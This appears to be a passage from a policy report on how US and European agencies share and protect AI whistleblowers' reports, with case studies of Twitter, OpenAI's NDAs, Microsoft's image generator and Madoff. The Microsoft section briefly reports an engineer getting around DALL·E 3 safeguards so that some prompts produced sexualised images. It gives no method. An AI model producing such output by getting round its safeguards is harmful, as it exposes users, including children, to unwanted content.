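Congress wrote the section for financial fraud, and it fits AI poorly. The SEC would struggle to show that it needed to share a warning about biological weapons "to protect investors", unless the warning also concerned a false statement to investors. State attorneys general can receive reports only for criminal investigations, whereas SB 53 carries civil penalties. California's Attorney General might count as a "State regulatory authority" instead, but the separate entry for attorneys general suggests that Congress meant to limit what they receive. The section does not define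 "appropriate regulatory authority", but the SEC's whistleblower rules define it as the federal banking regulators and any others that securities law designates, which appears to leave out the Federal Trade Commission.

These limits apply only to information that could reveal the source, so the SEC can share the rest more freely. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) says that staff may refer matters outside securities law to other agencies "in appropriate circumstances". The section also allows disclosures that comply with the Privacy Act, the federal law on personal records. That Act generally lets an agency release a person's records with their written consent, so a whistleblower could remove much of the difficulty by naming in writing the agencies that may see the full report.

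The SEC treats every tip as nonpublic, as its *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* explains, but it gives stronger secrecy only to people who submit their information to the SEC themselves, in the way its rules require. If California's Attorney General forwarded the engineer's report, that would not make the engineer an SEC whistleblower. The engineer would need to file separately to get the additional protection.

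### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refers concerns

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power and materials in the United States, has much more detailed rules. Under its *Management of Allegations* (2024), any employee who receives a safety concern should pass it to a coordinator within five days. A review board normally meets within 30 days of the NRC receiving the concern, or as soon as possible if the danger is urgent. If the matter is clearly outside the NRC's jurisdiction, the coordinator can refer it to the right agency without waiting for the board.

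The handbook tells staff to refer concerns that belong to other government bodies. For example, pollution that does not involve nuclear material goes to the Environmental Protection Agency. Staff should also tell the worker that they can contact the other agency directly. Before sending anything, staff must consider how to protect the worker's identity.

The clearest rule covers "Agreement States", which have taken over the regulation of some radioactive materials from the NRC. If a worker does not want the state to know who they are, the NRC still refers the concern but leaves out the name. The worker must then contact the state to get a response. The state learns of the concern either way, but its inspectors may be unable to ask the worker to explain it.

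In 2001, representatives of some states told the NRC that they did not want to receive concerns without names, according to the NRC's letter to state regulators, *Management of Agreement State Allegations and Concerns* (2001). The NRC proposed offering to arrange a conference call between reluctant workers and the state. The 2024 handbook still requires referral without the name.

A worker who is too frightened to give details can ask for "confidential source" status, which comes with a written agreement. Another agency that wants the worker's name must show that it needs the name for its legal duties and promise the same protection. NRC staff try to ask the source first. If the source objects or staff cannot reach them, only the NRC's commissioners can approve the release, and according to the handbook, they will normally refuse. The main exception is that senior officials can give the name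 to the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency working on the matter without asking the source or the commissioners.

Most workers do not have this status. The NRC may disclose their names to inform other state or federal agencies "in furtherance of NRC responsibilities under law or public trust", which is broad wording. A senior manager must normally approve the disclosure, and staff must notify the worker in writing.

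### What inspectors general may reveal

Inspectors general work within federal agencies and investigate the agencies' own staff, programmes and contractors. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* prohibits an inspector general from revealing the identity of an agency employee who files a complaint without that employee's consent, unless disclosure is "unavoidable during the course of the investigation". A related provision gives similar protection to people who report through an inspector general's website. This could cover an engineer at a company that sells AI to the government.

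This rule is simpler in principle than the SEC's. An inspector general needs the worker's consent or an unavoidable reason to reveal the worker's identity, and does not have to check whether the receiving agency is on a list. The weakness is that the inspector general decides what is unavoidable. PEER's *Inspector Generals*, a guide from a group that supports public employees, warns that a court may be unable to review that decision and that the worker may have no remedy. At intelligence agencies, an inspector general may also reveal the identity in a referral to the Justice Department, according to ODNI's *How Do I Report?*, guidance from the office that oversees those agencies.

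The NRC's system has an advantage over the other two because it handles the danger separately from the whistleblower's name. An inspector general has no general duty to refer a danger that another agency should handle, and the SEC may withhold the whole report if removing the identifying details would leave nothing useful. For AI reports, a legislature could combine the NRC's duty to refer with the SEC's legal requirement that the recipient maintain secrecy.

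### Four safeguards

#### Consent before sharing

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Case Management Intake Workflow*, which advises staff in the US House of Representatives, recommends getting consent "prior to any sharing". It also suggests asking the worker in the first conversation whether they have told anyone else and what limits they want on further use of the information.

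Consent lets workers keep a report away from officials they distrust, but it does little to protect them if they do not know what they are agreeing to. A checkbox that allows sharing with "other agencies" could cover a tax office or the company's largest government customer. Asking about each agency separately is better, but it takes time, and an anonymous worker may not check messages for days. A worker may also refuse out of fear, even when sharing would prevent serious harm. The NRC handles this by describing the danger to other agencies without naming the worker. It discloses the name only when a serious safety problem or another listed reason requires it.

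An agency could save time by asking for conditional consent at the start. The engineer might agree that California's Attorney General can see everything, the Federal Trade Commission can see the report without the name, and nobody else can see it without a further request.

#### Removing names

The simplest way for an agency to protect a source's name is not to collect it. SEC rules allow whistleblowers to submit tips anonymously through a lawyer, who gives the SEC the lawyer's contact details instead, according to LegalFix's *Confidentiality of submissions*, a copy of the rule. Investigators can still send questions through the lawyer. Whistleblowers must reveal their identity before the SEC pays them an award, but not earlier.

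Anonymity can be weaker than a worker expects. When someone phones the NRC and declines to give contact details, staff should record the caller's name or number from caller ID if it is available, and tell the caller that they did. A worker who calls from a desk at the company may therefore leave a name or number in a government file.

An agency that has the whistleblower's name can delete it before forwarding the report, but email addresses, job titles, file names and a document's author field can also identify the whistleblower. The NRC removes names and other identifying details where practical, but acknowledges that this can be impractical for the transcript of a long interview.

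#### Secure transfer

Encryption protects a report on its way between agencies, but it doesn't stop an official from printing the file after it arrives or quoting a distinctive sentence from it in a letter to the company. The NRC tries to limit this risk by giving identifying information only to staff who need it, marking the files and controlling where officials discuss them. When it shares a report with an outside agency, it has to rely on that agency to do the same.

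Agencies can also protect a source by sending less. The House guidance advises staff not to accept documents until they need them and have a secure way to receive them. An AI agency could send a summary first and keep the test file until the receiving agency has named an official to handle it. But if the evidence might disappear, the first agency needs to secure a copy immediately.

#### Exemption from public-records requests

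Journalists, competitors and the company itself can request documents from US agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Section 21F(h)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act exempts information that would identify an SEC whistleblower, but the NRC warns workers that FOIA may require it to reveal their identities.

States have their own public-records laws, so a state agency may have to release a document that a federal agency could keep confidential. In its 2001 letter, the NRC asked each state to confirm whether it could keep workers' names from the public. Section 21F(h)(2) largely solves this problem for SEC reports by requiring state recipients to follow the federal secrecy rule. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law. Without provisions like these, an agency should check the recipient's law before sending the name, because it cannot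 retrieve a document that the recipient has already released.

An exemption for a worker's identity does not necessarily cover the rest of the report. If officials black out the name but release a technical description, the company's managers may still recognise the author immediately.

### When the facts identify the author

A report can identify its source even after the name is removed, because very few people in an AI company may know what it describes. Suppose 12 employees in the invented case saw the missing weapons results, 40 saw the investor presentation and 15 worked with the private chats. Each part alone could have come from at least a dozen people. But if only two people belonged to all three groups, a report covering all three parts narrows the search to those two.

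The company can narrow the list of possible sources further with its own records, such as logs of who opened a file or who argued against the release. In 2017, US investigators traced an intelligence document leaked to a news outlet back to the contractor Reality Winner, partly by finding that she was one of only six people who had printed it and that she had emailed the outlet from her work computer. An AI company could run the same kind of search if a regulator's letter revealed which document the regulator had seen.

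This conflicts with the need to keep a report whole, because combining the parts makes the engineer easier to find. Agencies could share the complete file with each other but question the company about each part separately. They would also need to coordinate their timing, since managers who received letters from three regulators in the same week might guess that the letters had a common source.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally avoids asking a company about a worker's concern if giving enough detail would expose the worker, unless the worker has no objection. Its inspectors can examine the problem without mentioning that anyone complained. In an urgent case, however, the commission will normally ask the company anyway.

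An AI regulator could demand every dangerous-capability test from the past year instead of only the one the whistleblower described. This works best for an agency that already makes routine requests, as the AI Office has done since August 2026, because the company has less reason to suspect an informant. However, the company may take weeks to produce a year of tests, while a single file would take a day.

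An official can hide the author's style by rewriting the report, but may introduce mistakes if they don't understand the tests. The engineer who wrote the original is usually the best person to check the new version, provided the agency has a safe way to contact them.

### Model secrets and restricted information

Reports about AI models can contain trade secrets, such as training methods, along with prompts that make a model behave dangerously. Legal limits on disclosing trade secrets give federal and California officials a reason to cut technical detail, even when the receiving agency needs it.

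An engineer whose report needs to reach European officials may be safer going through a US agency than writing to them directly, because US federal trade secret immunity apparently does not cover disclosures to officials in Brussels. If the engineer gives the file to the SEC to report a suspected violation and the SEC later shares it with Europe, the SEC has made the foreign disclosure. The company could still argue about why the engineer disclosed the file, but its case would be weaker than if the engineer had sent the file to Brussels.

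Classified information is a different problem, because the government decides who may see it. A company's test results are usually unclassified, but they may be classified if the company did the work for a defence or intelligence agency. US law also treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private company. An engineer whose model produces such information should therefore not upload it to the SEC's website.

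*What is whistleblowing and why is it important?*, a page on the federal inspectors general's shared website, warns that workers who disclose classified information may not be protected unless they do so lawfully. It suggests contacting an inspector general, who can generally receive such disclosures. The NRC reminds workers with security concerns how to send classified material correctly, and makes separate arrangements if the setting is unsuitable.

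To see classified information, state officials need a security clearance and a reason to see it, and many lawyers who handle consumer or corporate cases will have neither. In that case, the federal agency would have to send California an unclassified summary. Sharing classified files with foreign governments usually requires security agreements, which are unlikely to cover a data protection regulator in Dublin.

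Export controls can restrict unclassified technical information, such as detailed methods for producing some chemical or biological agents. Sending this information to a foreign official may require a licence or an exemption. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so even a state agency may need to check who will open the file.

An agency can avoid many of these problems by sharing the conclusion without the method. A statement that the model failed its tests would seldom be export-controlled, and it may be enough for another agency to start asking questions. Similarly, a privacy regulator needs to know which dataset contains the private chats and how the company obtained them, but does not need the chats themselves in the first message.

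### Choosing a lead agency

A lead agency can protect the source as well as coordinate the response. Other agencies can send their questions for the worker through the lead agency, so only it needs the worker's name and contact details.

A statute can name the lead agency, or a memorandum of understanding can assign the role by subject. A central office can decide case by case, much as Ireland's Commissioner chooses recipients. Agencies can also agree among themselves after a report arrives. This is flexible but slow, and no agency will take the lead if each expects another to volunteer.

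The NRC's work with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shows what a lead agency can do. When a worker raises a concern about emergency planning outside a nuclear site, the NRC generally sends it to FEMA and asks for a response, which it uses to close the case. A memorandum between the two agencies sets out FEMA's responsibilities. The NRC keeps the case open while FEMA reviews the concern, so it should eventually follow up if a FEMA official forgets about it.

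AI laws rarely put one agency in charge of a response that involves several. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services share reports but puts neither in charge when other agencies are involved. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't name a lead agency for safety reports. New York divides the work between its attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services.

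The EU comes closest. Its AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, exclusive power to enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models. That makes the AI Office the natural lead on missing weapons results, but gives it no authority over a privacy or financial regulator. European data protection law names a lead authority only for cross-border privacy cases.

Legislators could have the first agency to receive a report lead by default until another agency accepts the job in writing, so that some agency is always responsible. The first agency would sometimes be unsuitable, so it should have to quickly offer the lead to whichever agency has power over the most urgent danger. A lead agency is also a single point of failure, so the others should be free to act if it does nothing.

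### The SEC as first recipient

Suppose the engineer in the invented case sends all three parts to the SEC two weeks before the release, filing anonymously through a lawyer and leaving out the dangerous prompts. Because the SEC is a federal authority, SB 53 would protect the engineer for giving the weapons warning if they are a covered employee.

Part (b), the false statement to investors, stays with the SEC. Its staff examine the tip and, if they think it deserves investigation, assign it to an enforcement team. That team has to keep a copy of the test results from part (a) as evidence, even if other agencies also receive copies.

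It would be most useful for the SEC to share part (a) with California's Attorney General. Only 12 people saw the results, so a detailed account could identify the engineer, and section 21F(h)(2) probably applies even if the account leaves out the engineer's name. The SEC would have to decide that sharing protects investors and that a state attorney general can receive the information for a civil case. Written consent from the engineer would be a clearer route. Otherwise, the SEC could tell California that the safety document appears to omit weapons tests and suggest asking for all of them.

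The AI Office can restrict the model's sale in the EU, but it is not a securities authority and may not be a law enforcement authority in the sense Congress meant. The SEC could send it a summary that does not reveal who the engineer is. To send more, the SEC would again be safest with the engineer's consent and a promise of secrecy from the AI Office.

Part (c), the private chats, raises the same difficulty with privacy regulators in Dublin and London, and perhaps with the Federal Trade Commission. A short description of the dataset, which any of 15 people could have written, might be enough for them to begin. The SEC should not mention the weapons results or the investor presentation in the same letter if the recipient might repeat them to the company.

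No law designates a lead among these agencies. The SEC is a poor candidate because it cannot judge the weapons tests or stop the release. It might be most practical for California to coordinate the American inquiries and the AI Office the European ones, while the SEC passes questions to the engineer's lawyer. Officials would have to agree to this within days, though none of them has a duty to seek an agreement.

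The engineer may not find out whether they did, because the SEC generally does not comment on its investigations. Its silence could mean that California has the file or that nobody has opened it. With two weeks left, the lawyer would do better to file with California's Attorney General and the AI Office on the same day, and to tell each agency about the others. Three agencies would hold the report from the start, which increases the risk of exposure, but the engineer would have chosen all three and could decide what each received.

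## What happened to reports that went to several agencies

Outsiders can follow a report through several agencies only if someone makes it public, and the cases that become public are a skewed sample. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers. They warn that such lists favour famous people and leave out those whose reports achieved nothing. The lists would also miss a report that several agencies handled well in private.

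Public cases can therefore show how agencies might handle a shared report, but not how often each outcome occurs. The public also sees little of what happens inside the agencies, because they rarely discuss their investigations. Of the cases below, only the oldest had a full official inquiry in which investigators could read the agency's emails and question its staff.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

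Peiter Zatko was Twitter's head of security from November 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he filed complaints with the SEC, the FTC and the Department of Justice, according to Whistleblowers Blog. He had help working out the recipients. An outside firm and lawyers from the nonprofit that represented him submitted the disclosures to the three agencies and to congressional committees, according to AIWI's profile of the nonprofit, *Whistleblower Aid*.

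Each agency had authority over part of the complaint. The Associated Press reported that Zatko accused Twitter of misleading regulators about its security and its fake accounts, and of breaking a settlement with the FTC. The settlement, which became final in 2011, required Twitter to run a comprehensive security programme for ten years and have an independent auditor assess it every other year, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The SEC could look at what Twitter had told investors. Zatko also alleged that India's government had placed an agent on Twitter's payroll, which was more a matter for the Justice Department.

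Twitter told CNN (2022) that this was "a false narrative". KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?* reports that the company also said Zatko had taken no part in the audits and did not fully understand Twitter's obligations to the FTC. Zatko said that his own staff, who knew the subject well, had told him Twitter had never complied.

Because the lawyers filed everywhere at once, Zatko did not depend on the SEC's limited power to share a whistleblower's report. But a Democratic congressional aide soon leaked the disclosure to CNN, which published its story on 23 August. The leak probably did Zatko less harm than it would do to an anonymous engineer, because the committees had received a redacted copy and he was willing to speak under his own name.

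Congress was the first recipient to act in public. The Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Zatko on 13 September, three weeks after the story appeared.

It is much harder to tell what the agencies did in response, partly because two of their most visible actions came before the complaint. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle a Justice Department case, brought on the FTC's behalf, over Twitter's use of phone numbers and email addresses for advertising. In June SEC staff sent Twitter a letter asking how it counted fake accounts. The letter became public in late August, when readers could easily have mistaken it for a response to Zatko.

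The FTC later investigated whether Twitter was keeping its promises. Details emerged in March 2023, when Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report attacking the number of demands the FTC had made of Twitter. By then Elon Musk had bought Twitter and dismissed much of its staff, and senior privacy and security officials had resigned. The FTC therefore had reasons to investigate apart from Zatko's report, and the public record does not show how much it relied on him.

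No agency announced that it was leading. The FTC was the obvious candidate to lead on the security failures, because the settlement was with the FTC and it had already divided work with the Justice Department in the May case. The SEC could pursue the statements to investors separately. Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department appears to have announced a case based on Zatko's account, though either could have investigated and closed the matter quietly. Even a successful SEC case might be hard to trace to him. KTVZ notes that he could qualify for an award if his information led to such a case, but the SEC publishes its award decisions without naming the whistleblower or the company.

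Attaullah Baig's complaint about WhatsApp later raised a similar combination of issues, involving weak security, an FTC order and statements to investors. The lawsuit over his dismissal became the most visible part of the complaint.

### The letter about OpenAI's contracts

Zatko's allegations fell within the powers of the agencies he told. But staff who worried about the safety of OpenAI's models in 2024 had no federal regulator of AI models to approach, so their lawyers found an issue that an existing agency had authority over.

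OpenAI had been asking departing employees to choose between keeping their vested shares and being free to criticise the company. LawAI describes the terms as a lifelong ban on criticism, even criticism based on facts that were already public. After journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI quickly apologised and promised to drop them.

On 1 July a lawyer wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the letter referred to a formal complaint already filed with the SEC. The legal basis was SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to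 privately held companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

According to Whistleblowers Blog, the lawyer, Stephen Kohn, identified at least four violations in OpenAI's agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) quotes the letter as citing "potential risks posed by the irresponsible deployment of AI" as grounds for urgency, a concern that had little to do with securities. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, KKC, made the stronger claim that the contracts stopped employees from raising legitimate safety concerns with federal regulators. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees'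 right to make protected disclosures.

This was a clever approach because it gave the SEC a question it could answer without knowing anything about AI. Removing a gag clause also helps with every later report, whichever agency receives it. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A company could comply by adding an exception for those reports, and an engineer might still be unsure whether the contract allowed them to warn another agency about biological weapons.

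The visible response again came from Congress. Later in July a group of senators sent OpenAI questions, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, about its non-disparagement terms and its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research. On 1 August Grassley (2024) told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he had obtained the letter to the SEC and feared that the agreements were stifling protected disclosures. Senators could raise the contracts and the safety research in one letter because they have no fixed remit, but they had no power to fine the company. The following May Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, whose ban on contractual waivers addresses agreements like OpenAI's.

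As far as is publicly known, the SEC has not penalised OpenAI over the agreements. It may have investigated and found that the company had already fixed the problem. OpenAI made its promise about six weeks before the letter, so the press and the employees who spoke out deserve the credit for it. The SEC was the natural agency to handle the agreements, but no agency was the natural lead on the underlying safety concerns, and nothing public shows whether SEC staff discussed those concerns with another agency.

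### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, seems to have chosen his own recipients. His letters, collected in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), are an unusually full record of someone looking for an official with power over an AI product.

In early December 2023 Jones found a way around some of the safeguards in DALL·E 3, the OpenAI image generator used in Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He reported this to Microsoft and then, on Microsoft's instruction, to OpenAI. On 14 December he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. He deleted the letter after his manager relayed a demand from Microsoft's legal department.

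On 30 January 2024 he wrote to Washington State's two senators, a member of the House and the state's attorney general. He later met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. On 6 March he wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. He also sent the board committee a link to more than 200 examples of troubling images. When given the prompt "car accident", for instance, the product sometimes added a sexualised picture of a woman.

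Beri and Baker found the same shift towards external reporting in their 30 cases. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to someone outside it. An agency that hears from a worker like Jones may therefore be the fourth or fifth recipient, and it needs to know who the others were.

Jones's January letter concentrated on the security flaw and on Microsoft's efforts to silence him. His letter to Khan was about marketing. It said that Microsoft promoted the product as suitable for everyone, gave no adequate warnings, and had refused to change its app rating from "E for Everyone" to a mature one. It did not mention the flaw, the January letter or the meeting in the Senate, so an FTC official could not have known from it that Washington's attorney general had been asked to look at the same technology. The focus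 on marketing suited a consumer agency, but it left each recipient with only part of the story. Jones offered to give the FTC more details, so an official could have learned the rest with one phone call.

Jones also did not identify a law that Microsoft had broken. He asked the attorney general and the members of Congress to look into the risks, and the FTC to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers. The FTC and the state attorney general can both pursue deceptive marketing, so either might have taken the lead on the missing warnings, but neither had general authority over what an image generator may produce. In January he suggested that the government create a way to report and track AI risks, which is close to the argument for a single office.

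Microsoft's internal reporting had a similar problem. Its Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that reached five people, and the office issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader of Copilot Designer told Jones that the office did not forward issues about the product to the team responsible for it. In its public reply, quoted by Fortune (2024), Microsoft recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels".

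The quickest visible result came from Microsoft. Two days after the broadcaster CNBC first reported the March letters, it found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts described in its report. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the change, although Microsoft may also have feared the FTC. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it could have questioned the company without the public knowing.

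### The FTC's investigation in 2026

The FTC would now be much more interested in a similar complaint from an AI engineer. On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The agency then sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding internal documents and marketing materials, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

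There is no public evidence that a whistleblower prompted the investigation. International Business Times links it to safety incidents, several of which the companies had disclosed themselves. But demands this broad would help conceal an informant if there was one.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn is not a clear example of a report to several agencies either, because no report by them to a government agency is publicly known. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the firings as evidence against letting AI companies regulate themselves, though Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer. Members of Congress then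 appealed publicly to OpenAI's chief executive, as they had in 2024. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Harry Markopolos and Bernard Madoff

Unlike these cases, the SEC's failure to catch Bernard Madoff was investigated in enough detail to show what officials told one another. The agency's inspector general, David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people to find out why it happened. Madoff ran a multibillion-dollar fraud, paying investors with other investors' money, until he confessed in December 2008. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992.

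The most detailed report on Madoff came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who did not work for him. Markopolos submitted three versions to the SEC's Boston office, although a different SEC office covered Madoff's firm, which was in New York.

| Version | What Boston did | What New York did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Kept it | Did not receive it |
| March 2001 | Sent it on | Dropped it a day after receiving it |
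| October 2005 | Sent it on | Investigated, but mostly other questions |

The first version failed because nobody passed it on. The likely reason, based on a passage from Kotz's findings in Talking Points Memo's *Madoff*, is that the Boston official who heard Markopolos explain his analysis did not understand it. A duty to refer reports might have helped, but an official who cannot follow a report may also not recognize which agency should handle it.

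Such a duty would not have helped the other two versions, which did reach the SEC's New York office. By 2005 Markopolos had listed about 30 warning signs under the title "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". The office gave most of the work to a lawyer who had joined the SEC 19 months earlier and had never led an investigation. The team focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures. It also turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence.

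Two other complaints led different SEC offices to open nearly identical examinations of Madoff. One came from a hedge fund manager in 2003, and the other was a set of emails that SEC staff found at another firm in 2004. For a time, both examinations were running without either team knowing about the other. Madoff himself told one team that the other already had the information it was asking for. The offices failed to coordinate even though they were part of the same agency and no secrecy law stopped them from sharing information.

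The failed investigations also helped Madoff bring in more money. He told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some invested because it had found no fraud. An AI company could use an inquiry the same way if the agency did not understand the company's tests. If the SEC looked into the engineer's report and closed the case because the investors had lost nothing, the company might tell customers that a federal regulator had reviewed its model and taken no action.

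Kotz found no evidence that bribes, personal ties or pressure from senior officials had influenced the work. Markopolos, who had feared corruption, agreed. *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009) confirmed the inspector general's account of his dealings with the SEC and blamed "systemic and structural incompetence". The Madoff case therefore strongly supports having people who know the subject read each report before anyone rejects it, but it is only weak evidence that companies capture their regulators.

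Kotz was considering that as a formal recommendation. He also wanted deadlines for assessing complaints and a record of who decided to act on or drop each one, and why. Markopolos wanted to go further and put all the country's financial regulators under a single organization, with a whistleblower office at the SEC and rewards for people who used it. Congress created the office and the rewards in 2010 but left most of the regulators separate. The two examination teams needed to be able to see each other's files, and a merger alone would not have solved that problem, since both teams already worked for the same agency.

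In 2011 the SEC introduced a central database for tips and complaints, which makes two of its offices less likely to repeat the mistake. The FTC and California's Attorney General keep their own records. If each opened an inquiry into the engineer's company, someone at the company might again be the first to notice the overlap.
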